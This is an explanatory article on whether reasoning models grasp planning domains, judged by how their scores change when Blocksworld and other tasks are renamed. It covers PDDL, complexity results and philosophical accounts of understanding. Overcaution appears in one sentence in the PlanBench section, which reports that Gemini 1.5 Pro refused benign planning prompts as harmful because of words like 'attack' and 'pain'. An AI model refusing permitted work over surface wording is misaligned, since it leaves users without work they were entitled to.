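# Do reasoning models understand the planning domains they solve? Evidence from renamed tasks

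## Renamed planning tasks and what they are meant to test

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that turns a given situation into a desired one. Researchers have written planning programs since the early 1970s, and have recently given the same tasks to large language models, which are trained to predict text. The models' training text includes an enormous amount of writing about trucks, cranes and piles of boxes, so a model's correct plan for moving boxes may come from the rules in the task description or from associations with the familiar words.

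To test whether a model relies on a task's rules or on its familiar wording, researchers change the words and keep the rules. For example, "pick up the block" becomes "attack the object". In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking tasks with the ordinary words and one of 600 with the replacements. Newer models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 much harder tasks under their normal names and 231 after renaming. These scores alone don't settle whether such a model has grasped the rules or gets its plans some other way.

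### Facts, actions and plans

A planning task describes the world with facts that can be true or false, such as "block B is on the table" or "the hand is empty". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The kinds of fact and the actions together form the domain. A task adds objects, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that starts in the initial state, meets each action's preconditions in turn, and ends in a state where the goal holds.

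The renaming experiments use what the field calls classical planning, in which the planner knows the whole state and the same action in the same state always has the same result. It has a compact mathematical form. Write pre(*a*) for the preconditions of action *a*, add(*a*) for the facts it makes true and del(*a*) for the facts it makes false. Action *a* is allowed in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is then

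(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state with the deleted facts taken out and the added facts put in. Nothing else about the action matters.

Researchers usually write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the actions and the kinds of fact, called predicates; a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The original manual, *PDDL*, describes the language's purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain, which it separates from the "advice" that most planners of the time also needed. A domain file therefore fully specifies what each action does but gives no hint about which action to choose.

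A classical planner is a program that reads the two files and searches for a plan. It can start from the initial state, work out which actions are allowed and what each would produce, and continue from the most promising results until it reaches the goal. The better planners guarantee that any plan they return is valid, and some also guarantee that they will find a plan if one exists. Language models offer neither guarantee, as Corrêa and colleagues note, so experimenters check their plans with a separate program. Both their team and the Arizona State group used VAL, which tests a plan against the formal rules and can identify the first action whose preconditions fail.

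### One task in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is the most common domain in this research. It has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. Five predicates describe its state: a block is on the table, a block is on another block, a block is clear (nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty. Four actions change these facts.

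| Action | Allowed when | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty | holding X | X clear, X on the table, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X clear, X on the table, hand empty | holding X |
| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y is clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

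In one task with three blocks, C starts on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The two halves of the goal interfere with each other. Someone who begins with "A on B" can move C aside and put A on B, but must then take A off again to move B onto C. Someone who begins with "B on C" can put B there immediately, but this leaves A under two blocks. Planning researchers call this task the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. It shows that a person can know every rule in the table and still choose badly. The shortest solution has six steps.

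| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; A and B are on the table and clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B; A and C are on the table and clear |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C; A is on the table; A and B are clear; hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A; B is on C and clear |
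| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, B is on C; hand is empty |

A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail the check because A is not clear while C is on it. Unnecessary steps do not make a plan fail. In one of the tasks that Valmeekam and colleagues print, GPT-4 needlessly moved a block from a pile to the table and used six actions where four were enough, but it still received full credit. Most of the scores in this field count valid plans of any length.

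### The same task in Mystery Blocksworld

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with other names. Picking up becomes "attack", putting down becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome" and unstacking becomes "feast". The predicates change too: "province" replaces "clear", "planet" replaces "on the table", "harmony" replaces "hand empty", "pain" replaces "holding", and "craves" replaces "on". Here is the action for picking up a block in PDDL, before and after:

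```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (holding ?x)))

(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (planet ?x) (province ?x))
  :effect (and (not (harmony)) (not (planet ?x))
               (not (province ?x)) (pain ?x)))
```

After the renaming, a model may attack an object only when there is harmony and the object has both planet and province. The object then has pain, and the other three facts become false. The three-block task now begins with these facts: c craves a, planet a, planet b, province b, province c, harmony. The goal is that a craves b and b craves c. The solution is to feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, and overcome a from b. These are the same six moves as before. The first, for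 instance, is legal because c craves a, c has province and there is harmony. It gives pain to c and province to a, just as unstacking C put it in the hand and left A clear.

### Why the renamed task is the same task

That the plan carries over is no accident of this example. Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, give the general definition, and they illustrate it with a Rubik's cube on which someone has consistently swapped the colours for others: the stickers differ and every solution still works. Let *r* be a renaming that pairs each fact and each action of one task with exactly one fact or action of another. The two tasks are isomorphic, meaning identical in structure, if three things hold:

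- the preconditions and effects of *r*(*a*) are the renamed preconditions and effects of *a*, for every action *a*;
- the renamed initial state is the initial state of the second task;
- the renamed goal is the goal of the second task.

The rest follows in a few lines. Because *r* is one-to-one, pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* exactly when *r*(pre(*a*)) ⊆ *r*(*s*), so an action is allowed in a state exactly when its renamed version is allowed in the renamed state. For the same reason, renaming the facts and then acting leads to the same place as acting and then renaming:

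*r*((*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)) = (*r*(*s*) \ *r*(del(*a*))) ∪ *r*(add(*a*)).

Because this holds at each step, the sequence of states in one task matches the sequence in the other, and the last state contains the goal in one task exactly when it does in the other. A plan is therefore valid if and only if its renamed version is valid.

A planning task can also be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every state and an arrow for every allowed action. With three blocks, Blocksworld has 22 reachable states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with the hand holding a block. Renaming changes the labels on the dots and arrows but not how they are connected, so the length of the shortest plan and the number of wrong turns stay the same. This depends on the renaming being one-to-one. If someone replaced both "clear" and "on the table" with "province", two different facts would merge and the graph would change.

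The proof covers the formal task, but not every prompt that experimenters have built from it. Valmeekam and colleagues gave models the tasks in both PDDL and English, and the English versions differ in more than vocabulary. The ordinary version describes blocks, stacks and a hand in natural sentences, and the reader has to infer that a block becomes clear once the block above it is gone. The Mystery version lists, for each action, which facts must be true beforehand and which become true or false. A gap in scores between the English versions therefore combines the effect of the names with the effect of how the rules are described. The PDDL versions isolate the effect of the names much better.

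### From a planning competition to language models

Disguised planning domains predate language models by about two decades. Drew McDermott built one, called Mystery, for the first international planning competition, which he organised in 1998. *AIPS Competitions*, a history of the early contests, describes Mystery's objects and actions as having "semantically useless names". According to Valmeekam and colleagues, McDermott used the disguise to check that the planners were domain-independent, as they were supposed to be, meaning that they could handle any domain from its rules alone. ICAPS's official competition page, *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, lists Mystery and a sister domain, Mprime, alongside undisguised domains such as Logistics.

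McDermott's Mystery was a transport problem with vehicles, cargo and limited fuel. Planner output for one of its tasks, *ipc 1998 mystery round 1 strips 14*, is full of actions named "overcome", "feast" and "succumb", applied to objects such as "curiosity", "wurst" and "pennsylvania". "Feast" moved a vehicle from place to place. The Arizona State researchers reused these odd words in Blocksworld.

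People quickly saw through the first disguised domain, Mystery, with the help of a program. *The Automatic Inference of State Invariants in TIM* (Fox and Long, 1998) describes software that gives objects the same type if they can gain and lose the same facts. The software doesn't use names, and Fox and Long used it to expose the transport problem underneath Mystery. Renaming therefore removes one way of recognising a domain but leaves its structure visible. In Mystery Blocksworld, a patient reader can work out the structure by hand, because "succumb" has a single precondition, "attack" exactly reverses it, and "craves" is the only relation between two objects.

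The Arizona State group led by Subbarao Kambhampati brought the method to language models. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) provides renamed versions of Blocksworld and Logistics as test tasks, along with code for producing further renamings. Mystery Blocksworld is still in use. *AlgoPilot* (2026) includes it among its test tasks and describes the renaming as preventing direct recognition of the domain, but Fox and Long's 1998 work suggests that renaming does not guarantee this.

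### Misleading words, placeholders and random strings

Researchers have replaced the names in several ways, and the choice affects which difficulties a model faces. In the version the Arizona State group calls "deceptive", the new names are real words, such as "attack" and "feast", whose meanings are misleading. A model loses the help of the original names and must also ignore what the new ones suggest.

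Neutral placeholders avoid the second difficulty. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) renames "on" to "pred7" and "stack" to "act3", which shows only that one is a predicate and the other an action. But the prompt printed in the paper still has a comment introducing the file as a blocks planning domain, and it names the domain "mystery-blocks", so a model could identify the domain largely from those lines.

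Some renamed tasks use random strings, which carry no meaning. In the randomised version from Arizona State, "pick up" becomes "1jpkithdyjmlikck". Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name with strings like this, a change they call highly adversarial for language models and irrelevant to classical planners. Random strings also make the task harder for a reason that has little to do with meaning. A language model processes text in short fragments called tokens, and a string of sixteen random characters takes up many of them, which the model has to copy correctly every time it mentions the action.

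*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) has the most varied collection, with twenty sets of names for Blocksworld. Most sets use real words from fields such as law ("prosecute", "acquit") and gardening ("plant", "prune"). One set consists of random letters and another of invented words such as "grample" and "chonder". One appears to reverse the original meanings, with "release" for picking up, "grasp" for putting down, "separate" for stacking and "combine" for unstacking. With many sets, an experimenter can see whether a result comes from renaming in general or from one unusual vocabulary. Comparing Blocksworld only with the version that uses "attack" and "feast" cannot show this.

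### Reasoning models and the intended inference

The models that now do well on these tasks are mostly reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are all reasoning models, and on some renamed tasks Gemini's trace reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. Older models could also write out steps if prompted. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 by showing it an example that gave the state before each action, the reason the action was allowed and the state after it. Reasoning models do something similar without an example, and at far greater length.

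Renaming a task changes its words but keeps its rules, so researchers hoped it would show which of the two a model relies on. If a model scores equally on both versions, it is presumably using the structure of the task. If it scores lower on the renamed version, part of its earlier success must have depended on the words. The Arizona State group drew the second conclusion about GPT-4, attributing its results to pattern matching because reasoning "should be robust to name change". Corrêa and colleagues also present their renamed tasks as a test of whether models reason over formal structure or exploit familiar tokens.

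The inference from falling scores is the safer of the two. If the prompts differ only in names and the drop is too large to be chance, the names made a difference. But the drop alone doesn't show how they made it. In one Mystery Blocksworld failure, GPT-4 was asked to justify each step. It proposed to attack object d and correctly listed the three required facts: planet d, province d and harmony. But planet d was false. In Blocksworld terms, GPT-4 was trying to pick up from the table a block that was sitting on another block. It had stated the rule correctly but was wrong about the state, and the score counts this the same as not knowing the rule.

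## Knowing the rules, recognising the domain and finding a plan

When GPT-4 tried to attack object d, it stated the rule correctly but got the state wrong. It would be odd to say flatly that GPT-4 did or didn't understand the domain, because "understand" covers several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. The questions below test six of them. Unless otherwise stated, the blocks are arranged as in the three-block task, with C on A, A and B on the table, and the hand empty.

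| Ability | A question that tests it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule knowledge | May the hand pick up A now? | No, because A is not clear |
| Recognition | Which well-known puzzle has the same structure as the domain with "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast"? | Blocksworld |
| Describing the domain | How do the four actions relate to one another, and what arrangements can they produce? | Two pairs of opposites; single-file stacks, with at most one block in the hand |
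| Judging what is impossible | Could A be on B, B on C and C on A, all at once? | No |
| Planning ability | How can the hand get A onto B and B onto C? | The six-step plan that starts by unstacking C |
| Execution | Take a tower of forty blocks apart from the top, putting each block on the table. What are the actions? | 78 actions, in the right order |

Knowing the rules means knowing what a single action requires and changes in a given state. Describing the domain also involves recognising useful regularities that don't appear in any single precondition or effect. For example, a block can have only one other block directly on top of it. This isn't written in the definitions, so a reader has to infer it from the fact that stacking X on Y requires Y to be clear and leaves Y no longer clear.

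Judging what is impossible requires an argument about every state the actions could produce. Suppose A, B and C formed a ring, each resting on the next. One of them must have gone into place last, say A onto B. Just before that, the hand was holding A while C was on A. But the hand can lift only a clear block, and nothing can be placed on a block while it is in the hand, so the ring can never form. For goals that say which blocks should be clear and what each should rest on, Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, turn this kind of argument into a quick check. Such a goal is reachable exactly when it mentions only blocks that exist, puts no block above itself, in two places or directly under two others, and puts nothing on a block that it also requires to be clear.

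### Knowing every rule and still finding no plan

The modern distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. One of Ryle's examples was a person who can recite all the rules of chess without being able to play. In planning, complexity theory gives a precise account of the gap between knowing the rules and finding a plan.

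Deciding whether a task has any plan is much harder than checking whether a single action is allowed. To check whether the hand may stack X on Y, one only has to look up two facts. The kind of planning defined earlier is called propositional STRIPS planning, after an early planning program. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and computer scientists believe that no fast method solves them in general. The result still holds if every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

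Simple rules can require very long plans. For example, a row of twenty lamps starts all off, and the goal is to have them all on. Each lamp has one action, which turns that lamp on and every lamp to its right off. The action is allowed only when that lamp is off and all those to its right are on. Each action is easy to check, but it only adds one to the binary number the lamps represent, so the shortest plan has seven steps for three lamps and 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 for twenty.

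With the lamps, only one action is ever allowed, so the planner has nothing to decide. Where several are allowed, a planner may choose one and take many more steps before finding that it can't reach the goal that way. Bylander's proof shows how hard this search can be by turning each transition of a computer with limited memory into a planning action. A general method for deciding whether plans exist could therefore also answer every question that such a computer can answer.

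The same paper gives a procedure that always reaches the right answer. To find out whether a plan of at most *N* steps connects two states, it tries every state as the midpoint and checks each half the same way. Halving a million-step plan twenty times leaves single steps, so the procedure needs to store only about twenty states at once. However, it can take a long time, because it may have to try every possible state at every level.

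These results describe the worst case, and many domains are far easier. But planning was intractable even though Bylander assumed complete knowledge of the initial state and of every action. So a model's failure to find a plan in a hard domain is weak evidence that it doesn't know the rules.

### Finding plans without knowing every rule

Blocksworld is one of the easy domains. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up solves every task that has a solution. According to Gupta and Nau, this takes at most 2*m* moves for *m* blocks, and each move consists of two of the four actions, one to lift the block and one to release it. The time needed to write the plan grows only in proportion to the size of the task. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, by Slaney and Thiebaux, describes programs that use better versions of this method. They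 handle ten thousand blocks in a second and produce plans close to the shortest.

The recipe even solves the Sussman anomaly, and someone can follow it without noticing that the two goals interfere. It puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which is the shortest plan.

According to Gupta and Nau, the hard part of Blocksworld is finding the shortest plan when blocks are "deadlocked". Suppose A is on B, and the goal is to have B on C with A on B again. B can't move until A is off it, and A can't go to its final position until B has moved, so A has to wait on the table. When several deadlocks overlap, one well-chosen move can resolve more than one of them, and finding the smallest set of extra moves is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method works in every case. Most experiments with language models don't test this difficulty because they accept valid plans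 of any length. A high score on ordinary Blocksworld is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability to search.

The recipe also works for someone who gets some of the rules wrong. A person who believes that the hand can hold two blocks at once would fail the rule test by answering that a hand holding C may pick up B. But this person could still solve every Blocksworld task with the recipe, because it always releases one block before lifting the next.

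The recipe no longer works if the table has room for only a few stacks, because the blocks may not all fit on it. Gupta and Nau note that this version needs a different algorithm. If the blocks also differ in size and no block may go on a smaller one, the shortest plan for some tasks grows exponentially with the number of blocks. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes at least 1,023 moves with three places and ten discs. Someone who knew only the recipe would be stuck, but knowing the rules would let them see which moves were legal and start looking for a plan.

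### How small slips ruin long plans

A model can also know the rules, choose a good method and still fail, because it miscopies a name or loses track of a block. The effect of such slips grows quickly with length. Suppose that each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A plan is valid only if all of its *L* steps are right, so the probabilities multiply:

P(valid plan) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᴸ.

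| Chance that each step is right | Valid plans at 6 steps | At 20 steps | At 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

A model that is right about single actions 99% of the time would score about 99 out of 100 on a rule test but solve only one in eight 200-step tasks. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would get perhaps one more answer right on the rule test but solve four in five of the long tasks. Two models can thus have very different planning scores because of a small difference in how reliably they apply the rules, which a rule test would barely detect.

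The same arithmetic applies to renaming. If long random names raise the rate of slips from one in a thousand steps to one in two hundred, success on 100-step plans falls from 90% to 61%, a drop that researchers could easily mistake for a loss of understanding.

Which steps count as "right" depends on the domain. In Blocksworld, every action has an opposite that undoes it, so a legal but pointless step never makes the goal unreachable. A plan fails only if it includes an illegal action or stops in the wrong state. In a domain with limited fuel, a legal detour can also make a plan fail by using up fuel needed to reach the goal.

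The formula *p*ᴸ does not require steps to be independent. The probability of a valid plan is exactly the product of each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. One mistake often leads to others, but this doesn't affect the probability because the first mistake already makes the plan invalid. However, *p*ᴸ is inaccurate when these chances vary from step to step.

The chance of getting a step right can depend on the step's position. A model may become less reliable as its trace grows and it has more to keep track of. Its success rate then falls faster than *p*ᴸ predicts when *p* is estimated from the early steps.

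Error rates can also vary between tasks. Suppose a model makes no slips on half of its tasks and is right on 98% of steps on the other half, perhaps because it misread something. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it solves 51% of 200-step tasks, instead of the 13% it would solve if its accuracy were 99% on every task. In the extreme case, a model that misreads a rule in one task out of ten and is otherwise perfect fails about a tenth of the tasks in which that rule matters, however long the plans are. How scores change with plan length is therefore a clue to the cause of failure. A success rate that falls by a constant factor with each added step fits slips, and a failure rate that stays the same at all lengths fits a misreading.

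Reasoning models can also draft a plan, detect an illegal step and repair it before they answer. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing a 200-step plan without an uncorrected error rises from 13% to 82%. Longer traces may therefore improve a model's scores even if its knowledge of the domain stays the same.

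### Whether right behaviour amounts to understanding

Linguists and psychologists have long separated what a system knows, its competence, from what it does on a given occasion, its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of humans with machines need the same distinction. For example, babies stare longer at puppet shows in which an object floats without support. This suggests that they expect the object to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

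Another of Firestone's cases shows how to test this distinction, which could otherwise be used to excuse every failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even without the vocal obstacle, it became more likely that the competence was missing. An experimenter can test a planning failure the same way, by shortening the names, asking about single actions, or letting a program keep track of the state, and then checking whether the model still fails.

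Conversely, a system may do everything right for the wrong reasons. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking things up. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins that way and types out the next line. It would answer anything sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. To the objection that the list would have more entries than the universe has particles, he replied that his argument required the machine only to be logically possible.

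In planning, such a machine can be quite small. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, so a table of 169 plans, one for each pair of starting and final arrangements, covers every three-block task. Ten blocks can stand in 58,941,091 arrangements, and the table would need about 3.5 quadrillion entries. Success on freshly generated ten-block tasks therefore rules out simple lookup, but not the recipe, which is one sentence long and solves every task the table would cover.

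Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), disputed Block's verdict on the table. McDermott, who had earlier disguised the Mystery domain for the planning competition, pointed out that nobody would need to write the entries by hand. If a program could model a human mind, software could convert it step by step into an equivalent table, much as a compiler optimises code. Anyone who credits the original program with thought would then have no clear reason to deny it to the table. The planning version is easy to build by running a classical planner on all 169 three-block tasks and storing the answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also attacks Block's argument, maintaining that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, a sufficiently varied test might reveal everything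 that matters.

Some philosophers go further and hold that understanding is just reliable success that carries over to new cases. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) argue in *The Mark of Understanding* that abilities are its proper mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding illustrates the general idea with car mechanics, whose understanding of how engines work lets them make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Critics such as Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that this sets it apart from ordinary knowledge, which involves them too.

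The ability view requires more of a language model than a high score. A domain with a changed rule is the counterpart of the unfamiliar engine. If a model solves Blocksworld under any names but fails when the table has room for only three stacks, its ability doesn't carry over very far. Stuart sets a stricter standard still in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, where practical understanding requires skills, which one learns, partly controls and is responsible for having.

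Researchers disagree just as much about whether language models in general understand language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey from that year which asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The survey predates today's reasoning models, but the paper's main warning, that a model can score well by using shortcuts, still applies. The language model BERT scored close to humans on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these cues, BERT did little better than chance. Renaming a planning domain likewise removes a possible shortcut to see how the score changes.

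Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if a model's correlations gave it abilities equivalent to human understanding. Blocksworld raises a small, exact version of this question. The recipe is a shortcut in that it avoids search, but it provably works on every solvable Blocksworld task, whereas BERT's cue was an accident of one test. Whether someone who uses the recipe "understands" depends on what they are supposed to understand. *Machine understanding* (2026) similarly treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and holds that a precise claim has to specify both. A model may understand how to solve Blocksworld tasks without understanding what the rules permit. A model together with an outside planner is also a different system from the model alone.

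### Five explanations and their predictions

A model could succeed or fail on a planning task in at least five ways. It might rely on familiar words, writing whatever usually follows them in texts about blocks and tables. It might recognise the renamed domain as Blocksworld and recall the standard method for solving it. It might know what each action does but be unable to search, so that it takes legal steps that don't reach the goal. It might know the rules and search with them, as a classical planner does. Or it might have learned habits through reinforcement learning that usually work, such as freeing a buried block before doing anything else, without learning the rules that explain why they work.

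Scores on renamed tasks are a poor way to separate knowing the rules, recognising the domain and finding a plan. A model could score the same with and without the original names because it recognises the domain, searches for a plan, or uses habits learned under many different vocabularies. Other tests help to distinguish these explanations. In a rule test, the model says whether an action is allowed or what it would change. With an outside planner, the model writes down the rules and a classical planner searches using them. If the experimenter supplied the correct rules, the planner would do equally well whatever the model knew. With an outside rule checker, the model chooses the actions and a program reports any unmet precondition. An unsolvable task has a goal that no plan can reach, such as the ring of three blocks, and the correct response is to say so.

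Changing a rule as well as the names is a good way to separate recall from reasoning. If the hand can now hold two blocks, a model that recognises Blocksworld and ignores the new rule will answer as if the hand could hold only one. The predictions below each assume that a model uses a single approach, but a real model may combine approaches, for instance by recalling a method for Blocksworld and searching for a plan in domains where it has no method to recall.

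| Explanation | Renaming | Rule tests | Outside planner | Outside rule checker | Unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with familiar words | Large drop, worst with misleading words | Good with familiar names, poor without them | Little help after renaming, because the model writes down wrong rules | Removes illegal steps but gives little idea of what to do next | Gives a plausible plan anyway |
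| Recognition plus recall | Little change if the model sees through the disguise, large drop if not | Good for the standard domain, wrong where a rule has changed | Little gain on the standard domain; wrong plans where a rule has changed | Catches slips and exposes changed rules | Spots well-known impossibilities, misses those that a changed rule creates |
| Rules without search | Little change; weak on difficult tasks under any names | Good under any names | Large gain | Little gain, because most steps are already legal | Right when a simple argument settles the matter, otherwise a guess |
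| Rules with search | Little change, apart from copying slips | Good under any names | Gain mainly on the longest and hardest tasks | Small gain from catching slips | Often right when the model can search all the possibilities |
| Learned action habits without full rules | Little change if training used many vocabularies, large drop if not | Gaps, especially for actions that successful plans rarely need | May do worse than the model alone, because the written rules are incomplete | Large gain in situations unlike those in training | Gives the usual kind of plan anyway |

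## How scores change when the names are replaced

Renaming is the easiest of these tests to run, and researchers have tried it on several generations of models. When the names were replaced, GPT-4 lost almost all its successes, the first reasoning models lost roughly half of theirs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its successes. The experiments used different names, plan lengths and limits on output length, each of which affects the size of the drop.

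### PlanBench, from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans have 2 to 16 steps. In the benchmark's original experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4 one solved example and asked it for a plan. GPT-4 solved 206 of the tasks with the ordinary names, 26 with misleading words in their place and 12 with random strings.

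Other models of the period did no better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) compared ten of them in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. Without an example, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B solved the most ordinary tasks, 376, but only five in Mystery Blocksworld. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 ordinary tasks and none in Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no plans for Mystery Blocksworld because it refused the requests as harmful, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain". The researchers left its score blank. Counting the refusals as failures would have shown a large drop that had nothing to do with planning.

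The group also gave GPT-4 a glossary that matched each Mystery Blocksworld word to its ordinary equivalent. A model that could translate the task, solve it and translate the plan back should then do about as well as on ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems with the glossary, compared with around 35% on ordinary Blocksworld, so not knowing what the words stood for accounted for only a small part of its difficulty.

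OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, was the first to solve a large share of the renamed tasks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues also tested the smaller o1-mini on tasks with random strings as names. The group added DeepSeek-R1 in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (2025), and its scores appear on the leaderboard in their code repository, *LLMs and Planning*.

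| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, shown one example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% |

For o1-preview these percentages amount to 587, 317 and 224 tasks. The tests behind the last two figures differ in more than the names, so the figures don't establish that random strings are harder for it than misleading words. For the random strings, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the English description with complete PDDL files, and they had found that earlier models did worse with PDDL than with English. They also generated new strings, because "attack", "feast" and the other misleading words had been public for years and might have been in o1-preview's training data. The loss of another 93 tasks could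 therefore come from the strings, the format or the loss of a possibly familiar vocabulary. Testing the misleading words in PDDL would have separated the effect of the format from the other two.

Scores also fall outside Blocksworld when the names are replaced. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 94% of 200 tasks with ordinary names and 52% with random strings.

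DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview are almost equal on the ordinary tasks, but o1-preview did better on both renamed sets and DeepSeek-R1 did better on a harder set with ordinary names. This harder set, also from PlanBench, has 110 Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. DeepSeek-R1 solved 53.6% of them and o1-preview 23.6%. Coping with longer tasks and coping with strange names therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. However, the early version of o1-preview seemed to have a limit on its reasoning tokens, since their number levelled off on longer tasks. Such a limit might explain its low score on the harder set, but not its lead on the renamed ones.

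### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

PlanBench's standard tasks are small, and with their ordinary names, all but the harder set are now too easy to show differences between the best models. Corrêa and colleagues therefore generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, using the size settings of a 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than a thousand steps.

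Each prompt contained the domain file, the task file, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools. For comparison, the researchers ran three leading classical planners on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks with either set of names. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score with ordinary names, then the score with random strings.

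| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 / 31 | 35 / 39 | 21 / 12 | 19 / 3 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 / 40 | 41 / 31 | 38 / 33 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 21 | 25 / 18 | 26 / 13 | 10 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 / 35 | 31 / 23 | 35 / 28 | 27 / 14 |
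| Rovers (explore a planet) | 31 | 16 / 15 | 11 / 13 | 14 / 10 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban (push boxes on a grid) | 22 | 15 / 14 | 14 / 11 | 15 / 7 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 45 | 45 / 38 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 / 34 | 30 / 28 | 27 / 21 | 16 / 9 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 / 231 | 233 / 203 | 205 / 152 | 157 / 93 |

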